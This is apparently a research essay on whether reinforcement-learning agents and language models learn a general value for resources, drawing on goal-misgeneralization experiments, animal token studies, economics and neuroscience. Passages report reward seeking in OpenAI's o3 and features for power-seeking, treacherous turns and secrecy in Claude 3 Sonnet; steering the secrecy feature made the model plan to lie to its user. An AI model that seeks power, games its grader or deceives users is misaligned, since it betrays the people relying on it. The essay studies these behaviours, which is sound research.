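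In a maze, the color of a key is highly available, but its role is much less so because the key's pixels don't show it. Within any one game, role predicts reward barely better than color does, which does little to offset its lower availability. Role becomes a clearly better predictor only when the game changes, for example when the doors disappear or the keys turn blue. These experiments used classification tasks, though, where each input comes with a correct label. An agent that explores will sometimes encounter exceptions that a fixed set of examples leaves out.

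Reinforcement learning has produced similar shortcuts. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than look for the coin. Brown and Young looked for general rules behind such failures in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained agents on one task or several in turn, using more than 100 training sequences, and tested them in over 250 environments unlike those they had trained in. They found that salient features drive generalization. "Salient" is close to what Hermann and colleagues mean by "available", so their result seems to hold for agents that learn goals as well as networks that learn labels.

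This puts a general want for resources at a disadvantage but doesn't rule it out. Availability corresponds roughly to *c* in the calculation above, and a large *k* can compensate for a small *c*. Availability can also change. For a network that has already learned to read, "something to spend" may be about as easy to extract as "yellow."

### What a general agent has to know

Richens and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which limits how much such an agent can ignore. They also prove that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices alone.

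The proof works somewhat like offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a worn key opens a certain door on 80% of tries. An observer has the agent choose whether to aim for the door opening at most *n* times in the next ten tries or more than *n* times. A competent agent chooses "more than" while *n* is 7 or lower and switches to "at most" when *n* reaches 8. The switching point reveals roughly how often the agent expects the key to work. More tries give a more exact estimate, and the same procedure works for any effect of any action. The procedure doesn't reveal such expectations in an agent that is good only at immediate goals, and that agent may have no model of what its actions do.

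The theorem makes the third outcome less likely for agents that are general in this sense. An agent that can pursue both delivering a key to the trader and reaching the exit has to distinguish having a key from standing at an open door. The theorem also answers part of Ngo's objection, since a network that got stuck before it learned the consequences of its actions wouldn't be competent at so many goals.

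But the theorem gives no reason to expect one feature for all resources. A complete model of a world with mazes and banks could consist of thousands of separate predictions, such as "this key opens that door" and "a purchase lowers this balance." The result concerns what an observer could work out from the agent's choices, so a simple readout might miss the knowledge, as with natural latents. The proof also assumes a finite environment that the agent observes completely, whereas an agent on a server sees very little of its environment.

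### Does varied training favor a general strategy?

One might expect training across many environments to strengthen whatever works in most of them. Van der Weij and colleagues, who developed Apollo Research's framework for why traits become more common, similarly predict that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The intuition is that each added environment leaves less practice for habits that work in only one, while a general strategy gets practice in all of them. They have checked the framework itself on several training setups.

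*Physics of RL*, the toy model from the first section, gives the conditions for this. In each environment the network can earn reward either by reasoning about the reward or by using skills that only apply locally, and practice in one environment partly carries over to the others. When all the environments are alike, the equations for many environments are the same as for one, except that whatever transfers is learned faster. Reasoning about the reward, the general strategy, then prevails over the local skills if it performs better and transfers at least as well. A note on the model adds that much of the discussion could equally apply to instrumental power-seeking.

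Gathering resources meets these conditions less clearly than seeking reward does. Every training environment has a reward, but some have nothing to save up. Skill at finding keys in a maze may also do little to help a network manage a budget. A commenter on the model argued that if the general strategy depends on local skill in each environment anyway, learning it may help the network less than continuing to improve the local skill. A network that "seeks resources" in a new game still has to find out which things in that game are resources, which is most of what the general strategy was supposed to save it from learning. The toy model leaves out this dependence by assuming that getting better at local skills does nothing for the general strategy, an assumption the model's author calls probably quite unrealistic.

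A strategy that seeks reward would also compete with a general want for resources, much like the sign of progress in the calculation, since a network that follows it can treat keys and money purely as means. Højmark and colleagues found some evidence of such a strategy in OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason before it answers. They used synthetic documents to teach versions from different stages of one training run that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for the same effect in the open model Olmo 3, using versions from before and after RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answers), and did not find it. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't produce the effect in every language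 model, but one failed replication on a different model is little evidence about which differences matter.

Varied training can also leave a network with several strategies. *Select and Improve* (2026) studied how reinforcement learning improves reasoning in models that had already seen more than one way to solve a problem. Training could make one strategy dominate, but it could also teach the model to use different strategies from its earlier training data for different problems. A network with that ability could keep one habit for mazes and another for trading, and choose between them by recognizing the kind of task. It would do well in both, and a general strategy would have no advantage until the network met a resource that none of its habits covered.

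The essay *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that when the kind of training changes over time, circuits are more likely to be learned if they are simple and useful in every phase. It also argues that long tasks with rewards create pressure toward instrumental power-seeking, but that a phase of imitating good examples could remove some of that tendency and leave the general abilities in place. In the terms of the calculation, such a phase would lower the weight on a shared resource feature without removing the feature. The network could still represent what money, keys and permissions have in common, and later rewards could attach value to that feature again.

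## What have reinforcement-learning agents been found to value?

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran a version of the first section's test of whether an agent keeps collecting keys after they stop being useful. They adapted a maze game in which an agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. When the agent reaches a key, the key moves into an inventory shown in the top right corner of the screen. When the agent reaches a chest while holding at least one key, the chest opens and one key disappears. Only opening chests earns reward.

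### Keys and chests

The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agents did not learn further during the test.

The agents routinely made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The extra keys earned them nothing, and the detours lowered their discounted reward by delaying the chest. Occasionally an agent was distracted by the keys in the inventory display and spent the rest of the game trying to collect them while chests remained unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that agents may have learned this goal partly because it offers more frequent feedback than opening chests alone.

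The detours lost the agents little reward. With the discount factor used, 0.999 per move, reaching a chest 50 moves late reduces its reward by about 5%. Still, the agents gave up some reward for keys that could not help them, which is a sign of intrinsic value by the test described earlier. That sign is weaker than it looks, because more keys always meant more opened chests in training, so the agents had no evidence that a key could be worthless.

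It is also unclear which part of the agent valued the keys. These agents had a value function, which predicts reward, and a separate policy, which chooses actions. Langosco and colleagues compared the two only in the coin game mentioned in the previous section, where the coin always lay against a wall at the right-hand end. The value function gave its highest predictions at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although the predicted reward typically peaked just before the wall. An agent's choices and its value function can therefore favor different things, and the detours for keys are evidence only about the choices.

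### Wanting the picture of a key

The agent's behavior with the inventory fits the skeptic's view well. An icon in the corner stands for a key the agent already has, so walking toward it can't give the agent anything more to use. If the agent had valued having something it could use, a full inventory would have been a reason to head for a chest. Instead it headed for whatever looked like a key, so it seems to have valued the image of a key.

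Another maze experiment had a similar result. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to value the color more than the shape.

The agents' movement toward the key icons is limited evidence of what they valued. Langosco and colleagues do not report how often it occurred. The agents saw one screen at a time and had no memory, so they could tell that they held keys only from the icons in the corner. They had to go to a key when it appeared in a corridor, but go to a chest when the same picture appeared in the corner. Because chests were plentiful in training, the agents probably seldom held many keys at once and so had little practice with a corner full of icons. They may have mistaken the icons for keys they could collect. An agent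 with a general want for resources could make that mistake too.

The larger problem is that nothing in training favored a shared feature. The game had one resource, which always looked the same, so by the previous section's reasoning even a network with a weak general feature would have attached nearly all of the value to pictures of keys. Both sides should expect local value in this game, so finding it doesn't support one side over the other.

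### How training changes the appetite for keys

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version in which a mouse moves around a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while key-rich levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The mouse earns 1 point for each chest it opens, and a level ends after 128 moves or when the mouse has opened as many chests as the keys allow. The researchers varied the share of key-rich levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines, and then tested the agents on key-rich levels.

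In this version, the network receives the level as five separate grids, which mark the walls, the mouse, the unopened chests, the keys still in the maze and the keys in the inventory. A held key no longer looks like an uncollected one. Agents still collected too many keys, so confusion between the two can't fully explain the earlier result.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain the mistake using a proxy goal, which rewards much the same behavior as the real goal in most training levels but different behavior elsewhere. Here the proxy gives points for keys as well as chests, for example 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, where η is between 0 and 1. They never trained an agent on this proxy, but they checked whether agents acted as if pursuing it by measuring the average number of keys in the mouse's inventory. There are only three chests to open, so a mouse that carries more than three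 keys is probably giving keys too much priority.

A little arithmetic shows how easily this could happen. Leaving aside discounting and blocked paths, *n* keys in a level with *m* chests are worth

$$\min(n, m)$$

points. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, that is always just *n*. A value function that adds 1 point per key is exactly right there and never has to count the chests. In a key-rich level, the same function puts the full set of keys at 10 points, when they can earn at most 3. One local feature with a weight that was correct in training is enough to produce the hoarding. A general resource feature with the same weight would produce it too.

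With the standard training method, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, agents kept prioritizing keys until about 10% of the training levels were key-rich. In the coin game, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels made the agent much better at pursuing it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why rare levels may not be enough to correct an agent's mistake. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels are key-rich. An agent that fails completely on those levels lowers its average score by at most 0.01. Real training stops short of the best possible score, so it can easily leave a mistake of that size in place.

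The alternative Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied picks training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own score. An agent that chases surplus keys has high regret on levels with many keys, so it is trained on those levels more often. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is nearly as low as possible will score nearly as well as possible on any mix of the available levels.

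In practice, the results depended on how well the best possible score was estimated. Their most flexible method, called ACCEL, also makes small edits to levels that the agent finds hard. When the researchers supplied the exact best score, which they found by checking 21,600 orders for collecting keys and chests, ACCEL prevented the problem at every nonzero share of key-rich levels they tested. When ACCEL instead used the highest score seen so far on each level, it did worse on keys and chests than drawing levels at random. Chests are scarce in key-rich levels, so the agent rarely gets a high score by luck. The estimate of the best possible score therefore stays too low, and the agent seems to have nothing left to learn from the level.

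Hoarding surplus keys isn't a fixed result of reward training. The agent stops when it gets enough evidence that chests limit what keys are worth. Neither version of the game had coins, so it's unknown whether an agent that had learned to stop hoarding keys would still hoard a second resource like that.

### What have researchers decoded from game-playing agents?

If an agent meets only one resource, its behavior alone can't show whether it represents that resource with a local feature or a shared one. Several groups have used trained readouts, usually called probes, to look inside game-playing agents.

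In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) studied agents that play Capture the Flag, in which two teams try to carry off each other's flags. The agents learned from pixels and game points, on randomly generated maps. The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each one about five moments, some before and some after the current one, which made 200 features. For each feature, they trained a linear classifier to predict the answer from the agent's internal state, using 4.5 million game situations.

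Each classifier's score is how often it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing scores 50%. The classifier for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91%, compared with 70% for a more basic agent. The activity of one neuron also showed whether the teammate had the flag.

These features are modestly general because they don't depend on one map. But they are about flags, which a player can't spend or put to several uses. Jaderberg and colleagues also didn't alter the decoded features to see whether the agent would act differently. They showed that the value function's output was sensitive to the pixels depicting flags and other players, but this doesn't connect value to any particular decoded feature. The value the agent assigns to flags is also weak evidence about instrumental value, because picking up the opponent's flag was one of 13 events that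 could earn reward directly.

OpenAI Five is more relevant because its game, Dota 2, has real resources. Two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and players earn gold and spend it on items. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small networks to read the agent's memory and predict future gold, a player's wealth relative to teammates, and events such as the destruction of a tower. They found evidence of plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead. They report accuracy scores for predicting attacks on buildings, but not for predicting gold. The scores improved over training, although those for the team's own attacks peaked early. The small networks had several layers, so they could compute more of the predictions themselves than a linear readout could. The study also didn't alter the decoded information to test whether the agent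 used it.

A good readout for gold would have shown little anyway, because the network received gold as an input and was directly trained to pursue it. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the main paper on the agent, describes both the input and a reward of 0.006 per unit of gold gained, which the agent kept after spending the gold. Winning the game was worth 5, so gaining about 830 gold brought as much reward as a win, before adjustments for game time and for sharing rewards within the team.

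A script also bought the agent's items on a roughly fixed schedule, so the network never had to choose between uses for gold, and that choice is what makes gold a resource. The prediction of relative wealth affected play only because another script used it to decide which player should buy items for the team. Nobody showed that the network itself relied on the prediction. OpenAI also trained a smaller agent on wins and losses alone, and it learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently. Gold could have mattered to that agent only as a means of winning, so the agent would be a much better subject for a probe.

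The most interesting result in Raiman and colleagues for this dispute is that OpenAI Five's representations of actions with similar roles grew more alike during training. OpenAI Five represented each action, including the use of each item, as a list of numbers that it adjusted during training. The researchers took pairs of actions that do similar jobs in the game and measured how similar their lists were, on a scale where 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. At the start, these pairs were no more alike than any others. Their similarity had clearly risen by about 5,000 training steps and leveled off around 30,000, while the average over all pairs stayed near 0.03.

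Since the actions started out equally dissimilar, the network must have grouped them by what they do. This counts against the view that reward-trained networks can group things only by appearance. But such a grouping is far from a general category of resources. The researchers chose the pairs in advance, the actions all belonged to one game, and two items that do the same job have much more in common than a key and a bank balance.

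In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent used what their probes found, which neither study of the previous two games did. Their agent plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid, and a bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction, if any, from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off it.

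Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers and took as input only the network's activity for one square. The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the raw board, so the network had computed something that the board doesn't directly show. Bush and colleagues then changed these representations inside the network and steered the agent into forming and carrying out different plans. The debate about resources lacks this kind of evidence. But the decoded quantities are tied to squares and boxes, and represent where things will go rather than how many possibilities the agent has left.

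*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that material (the total worth of a side's pieces) helped to predict AlphaZero's evaluations early in training, and that mobility became important later. Material and mobility are the closest chess equivalents of resources and options, but both are defined in terms of chess, and a correlation with AlphaZero's evaluations doesn't establish that it uses either one.

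### A test with a held-out resource

None of these experiments trained an agent on several resources and then tested it on one that had never brought it any reward, which a decisive test would need to do.

Suppose an agent trains on eight small games, each with its own resource, such as keys, fuel, tickets or ink. The resources should look as different as possible and appear in different parts of the input. Otherwise the agent could rely on a common cue, such as a number that goes up. Each resource should also be useful for several goals, and the game should reveal the current goal late, as in the two-room maze described earlier.

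Batteries appear in none of the eight games. A picture of a battery doesn't reveal what it does, so the agent needs a chance to find out without earning reward. If the agent has a memory or some other way to learn from what it sees, researchers could give it a period of free play in which batteries power several different machines. A decoy object, equally new and common, would do nothing. The researchers would then place a battery and a decoy at equal distances from the agent and record which it picks up, before any battery has led to reward.

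If the agent prefers the battery, something has carried over from the other resources. The agent might have learned to value resources in general, or it might have worked out that it will need to power a machine. To tell these explanations apart, some levels should contain no machines, and fetching a battery there should take a few extra moves.

| What the agent has learned | Battery, with machines in the level | Battery, with no machines |
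|---|---|---|
| Separate values for the eight resources | No preference over the decoy | No preference over the decoy |
| A general value for resources | Prefers the battery | Fetches the battery at a cost |
| How to plan, with no stored value for resources | Prefers the battery | Leaves the battery |

The middle row assumes that the general feature responds to batteries whether or not a machine is present. If the response depended on a machine being present, the agent would leave the useless battery, as a planner would, and researchers would have to look inside the network to tell the two apart. They could train a readout on the eight familiar resources, check that it also works on batteries, and suppress the feature it finds, much as Bush and colleagues altered plans. If the agent then stopped seeking both keys and batteries but could still navigate, one feature would represent the value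 of both.

If the training games never contain more of a resource than the agent can use, it will probably hoard for the same reason the keys-and-chests agents did. If surpluses are common, the agent may learn to stop at what it needs, and the test could miss a preference for resources that training without surpluses would have produced. It would be best to train separate agents with and without surpluses. Researchers should also vary the number of training games, since a faint shared feature may gain noticeable value only after many of them. They should hold out each resource in turn, in case a held-out resource such as batteries happens to resemble a training resource such as fuel. They should measure the value function separately from the agent's choices, because the two diverged so far in the coin game.

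The same design can be extended to options. After training on resources it can spend, the agent would choose between two equally long routes, one of which leaves more exits open. If it preferred that route before the extra exits had ever led to a reward, this would suggest that it had generalized from valuing resources to valuing options.

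## Do people and animals treat resources as one kind of thing?

The agents that hoarded keys had encountered only one resource, whereas pigeons can learn about several and people deal with many. People also have an explicit concept of money. The skeptic says that resources are one kind of thing only to human observers, which seems to assume that people do treat them that way. Psychologists and economists have tested this assumption.

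### Tokens for one reward and for several

A conditioned reinforcer is something that starts out neutral but comes to strengthen behavior because it leads to a reward such as food or water, as a token that can be exchanged for food does. The psychologist B. F. Skinner called a conditioned reinforcer generalized if it leads to two or more kinds of reward. He expected generalized reinforcers to be more effective, because a food token should interest only a hungry animal, while a token for food or water should also interest a thirsty one. His standard example was money. He thought that success in controlling one's surroundings becomes reinforcing in much the same way, because it comes before many different rewards. That is close to saying that people learn to value options in general.

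Skinner also thought that generalized reinforcers could keep reinforcing behavior after they stopped leading to other reinforcers. In a passage on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Contingencies of Reinforcement. Chapter 3* page, he says that money reinforces people "even when they do not exchange it for other things," so a miser might starve rather than spend it.

In 1936, Wolfe let chimpanzees choose between poker chips that bought water and chips that bought peanuts, and they generally took the chips for whichever they were short of. Hardly anyone tested generalized tokens, which buy more than one kind of reward, in animals until DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues did so with six pigeons in *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy* (2014). Each pigeon's chamber had a food panel at one end and a water panel at the other. The tokens were small lights. The pigeon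 pecked one key to light a token and another to start an exchange period, when it could trade in the tokens it had earned. Green tokens bought food, red tokens bought water, and white tokens bought either.

In one experiment, pigeons had free food in their home cages but had to work for water. They could earn tokens at only one panel at a time. At the food panel, they earned about twice as many white tokens as green ones, and they usually crossed the chamber to trade the white ones for water. This shows little more than that the pigeons were thirsty. The water panel gave a better comparison, because red and white tokens there each took one peck to earn and could be traded for the same drink. On average, the pigeons earned 3.65 white tokens for every red one, but one pigeon favored white by 10 to 1 and another favored red by almost 3 to 1. The pigeons had also practiced more with white tokens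 during training, which might explain part of the preference.

DeFulio and colleagues then made food scarce instead of water and raised the number of pecks needed to earn a token. When specific tokens took 25 pecks and white ones took one, the pigeons stopped earning specific tokens. They gave up white tokens to a similar degree only when each took as many as 100 pecks. Part of this difference comes from the setup, because a pigeon could always replace a green token with a white one, but at the water panel only a white token would get it food. DeFulio and colleagues also point out that only one good was scarce at a time, so their white tokens were closer to reinforcers for a single need than to money.

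Tan and Hackenberg (2015), in *Pigeons' Demand and Preference for Specific and Generalized Conditioned Reinforcers*, made food and water scarce at the same time. Six new pigeons chose between two kinds of token at a time. They preferred food tokens to white tokens, which they could trade for either good, and white tokens to water tokens. They mostly traded white tokens for water when the alternative was a food token, and for food when the alternative was a water token. So a white token had no fixed value and stood in for whichever good the other token didn't provide.

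Measures of how much the pigeons valued the tokens also gave conflicting results. When the work required to earn a token increased from one day to the next, the pigeons tolerated the most work for food tokens, then for white tokens, then for water tokens. When it increased after every reward within a session, the amount of work they tolerated did not differ reliably among the three kinds of token.

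In *Substitution Effects in a Generalized Token Economy with Pigeons* (Andrade and Hackenberg, 2017), four pigeons from the 2014 study could choose among all the tokens on both panels, each of which took five pecks to earn. Three pigeons earned mainly white tokens, while 89% of the tokens the fourth earned were specific. When everything on one panel was changed to require 50 pecks (100 for one pigeon), most of the birds earned more white tokens on the other panel, where they took fewer pecks, and crossed over to spend them. The number of tokens they earned fell by only 18%.

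Andrade and Hackenberg also checked whether their pigeons behaved like Skinner's miser. When the pigeons had free food and water outside the sessions, they earned 44 tokens per session, down from 236. When they could no longer exchange tokens for anything, they earned very few within a few sessions, whether or not they had free food and water at home. So even after years of practice with tokens, the pigeons didn't keep collecting them for their own sake.

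The dispute is about whether several unlike things share one value, but a white token is one visible thing that leads to several rewards. The experiments came closest to testing this during preparation for Tan and Hackenberg's study, when pigeons that had learned about green and red tokens started working for white ones without explicit training. Some learning carried over, but the white token was another flashing square on the same screen, so the pigeons may have responded only to its appearance.

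### Gas money and food money

Standard economic theory treats money as fungible, meaning that a dollar is worth the same wherever it comes from. Under the mental accounting hypothesis, people treat money from different sources differently. Many households do keep separate budgets for things like food, gas and entertainment.

Hastings and Shapiro (2013), in *Fungibility and Consumer Choice*, tested fungibility with purchases of gasoline, which comes in regular, midgrade and premium. Suppose a household with income *M* has to buy one unit of gas, at a price *P* that depends on the grade. If the price of every grade rises by Δ, the household has *M* − (*P* + Δ) left for everything else. If its income falls by Δ instead, it has (*M* − Δ) − *P* left. These amounts are equal for every grade:

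$$M-(P+\Delta)=(M-\Delta)-P.$$

A household that treats money as fungible should therefore choose the same grade in both cases.

Hastings and Shapiro examined 10.5 million gasoline purchases by 61,494 households between 2006 and early 2009. A $1 rise in the price per gallon, which costs a typical household about as much as losing $1,200 of income, made households 1.4 percentage points more likely to buy regular gas. Comparing richer and poorer households suggests that losing $1,000 of income would make them less than 0.1 points more likely to do so. In the full model, the value of an extra dollar to a household rose 15 times as much after an increase in gas prices as after an equal loss of income. According to Chicago Booth, if households treated all money as interchangeable, the 2008 price spike would have had to cut their incomes by almost $100,000 to explain the shift to regular. Later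 that year, gas prices fell while the economy worsened, and households switched to higher grades.

The effect didn't spread to other goods. Poorer households bought cheaper brands of orange juice and milk, but gas prices had no significant effect on which brands people chose. People treated money locally, but this can't depend on how the money looks, because a dollar spent on gas looks the same as one spent on milk. They seem to have divided their money by what it was for.

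It's less certain that people kept a separate gas budget. Hastings and Shapiro compared that explanation with two others: that people dislike having less to spend than they expected, and that high prices draw their attention away from quality. The budget model fit best, but the other two models matched the data almost perfectly once Hastings and Shapiro relaxed some of the models' assumptions. If the cause is attention, people may not sort their money into separate budgets at all.

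Food benefits provide a test with larger sums of money. SNAP (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, formerly food stamps) gives low-income households in the United States a monthly sum that they can spend only on groceries, so a SNAP dollar is a bit like a green token and a cash dollar like a white one. But the restriction should make no difference to most recipients, because they spend more on food than they get in benefits. For example, a household that buys $300 of groceries has $1,400 left whether it starts with $1,500 in cash and $200 in benefits or with $1,700 in cash.

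*How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?* (Hastings and Shapiro, 2018) followed nearly half a million regular customers of a grocery chain. After joining SNAP, households spent about $110 more per month on food that the program covers. Each dollar of benefits raised food spending by 50 to 60 cents, while a dollar of cash raised it by 10 cents at most. Estimates based on when people left the program and on changes in the law gave the same range for benefits. The gap remained even for households whose benefits should have been as good as cash. Recipients also made less effort to save money with coupons or store brands, but only on food that SNAP covers. In interviews at a food pantry, people often said they would spend extra benefits differently from extra cash.

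Earlier estimates vary. Hoynes and Schanzenbach (2009) found that a dollar of food stamps raised food spending by 16 to 32 cents when the program began, and they couldn't rule out that cash had the same effect. But a newer study, Hacıoğlu Hoke's *How were Extra Benefits Spent?*, supports the larger figure, estimating that households spent about half of their additional benefits during the pandemic on food. In a Federal Reserve note on the same question, Hacıoğlu Hoke (2025) reports little to no change in other spending.

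All of these households presumably knew what money was, but they still didn't treat it uniformly. The separation wasn't rigid, though. In the model that Hastings and Shapiro fitted to their data, a household would give up only 0.84% of its monthly consumption to avoid the discomfort of departing from its default food spending by $100. How people spend a resource also differs from how much they want it, so a family could be equally glad to receive $100 in cash or in benefits and still use the two differently.

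### Does the brain have one code for value?

A person choosing between an ice cream cone and a magazine has to compare them somehow. Many neuroscientists think the brain does this by representing the value of unlike things in a common currency. McNamee, Rangel and O'Doherty (2013) tested this idea in *Category-dependent and category-independent goal-value codes in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* using functional MRI, which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. They trained a classifier to read an item's value from the pattern of activity. Like a readout trained on keys and applied to bank balances, a classifier trained on one category of goods should work on another only if the two categories share a code.

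McNamee (2014) concludes that the brain represents value both in the abstract and in ways that depend on the type of item. One region of the medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, represented value in the same way across categories. Lower down, separate areas had their own value codes for food and for consumer items.

Later experiments have found similar divisions. *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Expectation-Guided Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which people learned that certain symbols predicted certain smells. Each person got one sweet smell and one savory smell that they found equally pleasant, plus weaker, less pleasant versions of both. Activity in the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, showed which smell a person was expecting. Activity nearer the middle showed how pleasant the smell would be, whether it was sweet or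 savory. *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex* describes a task with sounds and images in which some value signals were specific to one sense and others were common to both.

*Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* points out a weakness in the evidence for a common code. The earlier studies that predicted value across categories used only rewards, and a better reward also attracts more attention. Their classifiers might have picked up how significant an item was to a person rather than how good it was. Punishments help separate the two because they are significant but bad.

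*The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* argues that the brain needs a common scale for rewards but not a common currency. In one experiment, a taste in the mouth and warmth on the hand produced activity in the same range, so the brain could compare them. But the brain also has to represent which reward is available, because an animal that knew only that something good was nearby wouldn't know whether to eat it or warm itself by it.

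A brain could have a general code for value without having a code for resources, just as a network can track expected reward without representing keys. According to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, the brain regions that respond to the value of money also respond to pleasant smells, attractive faces and beautiful scenery, even though people can't spend scenery as they can money. To find a code for resources, researchers would have to compare things that a person values equally but that differ in how many goals they serve, such as a sandwich and a five-dollar bill. They could then check whether a classifier that separates flexible goods from single-use ones also works on new kinds of goods.

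*How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior* comes closer, reporting that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex represents items by how useful they are for the current goal. In its opening example, a castaway has to choose between a metal chair and a wooden one to burn for warmth. Like the goal-derived categories discussed earlier, though, this kind of usefulness concerns one goal at a time, whereas a resource serves several.

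Pigeons and people thus seem to combine general valuation with local valuation, and people keep the local kind even though they have a concept of money. Finding a local value in a learner is therefore weak evidence that it lacks a general one, and a learner with a general value may still treat some resources differently from others.

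## Do language models have a general concept of resources, and does learned wanting attach to it?

People treat money locally even though they have a general concept of it. Language models learn from what people write, which weakens the skeptic's argument from raw input, because English sentences about keys, cash and passwords resemble one another in many ways. People write about spending, saving, wasting and running out of money, time, fuel and goodwill, and about gaining and losing access and influence much as they do cash. Chess writers talk about having more space, and they call a hidden saving move a "resource."

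A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, in a stage called pretraining that involves no reward. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes the idea behind most learned representations of words, which is that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. After "we have almost run out of," the next word could be money, time or fuel, and similar sentences may follow each. A model that represents the three alike can use what it learned about one to predict text about the others.

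In this way, a language model learns the human category, along with its faults. If people use one word for two unlike things, as with jade, their writing will push a model to represent the two together whether or not they form a real kind. So even if resources are a kind only for human observers, a model trained on their writing could still have the concept. The open questions are whether it has one general feature for resources and whether later training attaches value to that feature.

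### Power-related features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, searched for features inside Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized model. At each token, the model's middle layer produces a long list of numbers, **x**. To break this list into parts that people can interpret, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites it as a sum:

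$$\mathbf{x}\approx \mathbf{b}+\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Each **d**ᵢ is a fixed direction, *f*ᵢ is how active feature *i* is at that token, and **b** is a constant. Training penalizes both errors in the sum and overall feature activity, so only a few features are active at once. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

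Templeton and colleagues worked out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activated it most. They then tested its influence by fixing its activity at a chosen value while the rest of the model ran as usual.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports features for influence and manipulation, treacherous turns, biding one's time while hiding one's strength, and secrecy. The influence feature responds, for example, to advice on staying on a boss's radar. When the researchers held the secrecy feature at five times its highest observed activity, the model planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. The paper reports that the power-related features also changed the model's outputs, but the example it gives is secrecy.

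Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of these features. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things, and we should expect a model trained on many stories of betrayal to have features for betrayal. They also usually had to push a feature beyond its normal range to get interesting results. The experiments therefore show that the features can affect behavior, but not that the model normally uses them to pursue power.

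These features mostly concern how people scheme, so they are quite different from a feature for keys, money and permissions. Other results in the paper are more direct evidence against the skeptic. A feature for software backdoors also responds to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewelry with a concealed USB drive, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. These things look nothing alike, but each gives someone secret access. Other features respond to a given position in a list, whatever item is there. Language models can therefore have features for the role that something plays.

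Other features are less general. Some that respond to Python code also respond to code in similar languages such as Java, but not to code in more distant ones such as Haskell. A resource feature might have similar limits.

Even a thorough search with this method might not show whether the model has a general concept of resources. The autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activity, so they may have missed some features. Rarer concepts also needed larger autoencoders, and Templeton and colleagues mention that an autoencoder can split or group fine-grained concepts in misleading ways. For the same model, one autoencoder might find a single feature for resources while a larger one finds separate features for cash, time and access.

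### One direction or several?

Researchers can also look for a chosen trait directly. They record the model's internal activity under prompts that call for the trait and under prompts that call for its opposite, average each set, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction in the model's internal space. Adding that direction to the model's activity while it runs is called steering.

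Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, did this for seven traits, including power-seeking, in four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They compared the directions by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert},$$

which is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence had an average cosine of 0.367 with one another in Gemma 2 9B but only 0.007 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Squaring the cosine gives the share of one direction that lies along the other, so even in Gemma the average overlap was only about 13%.

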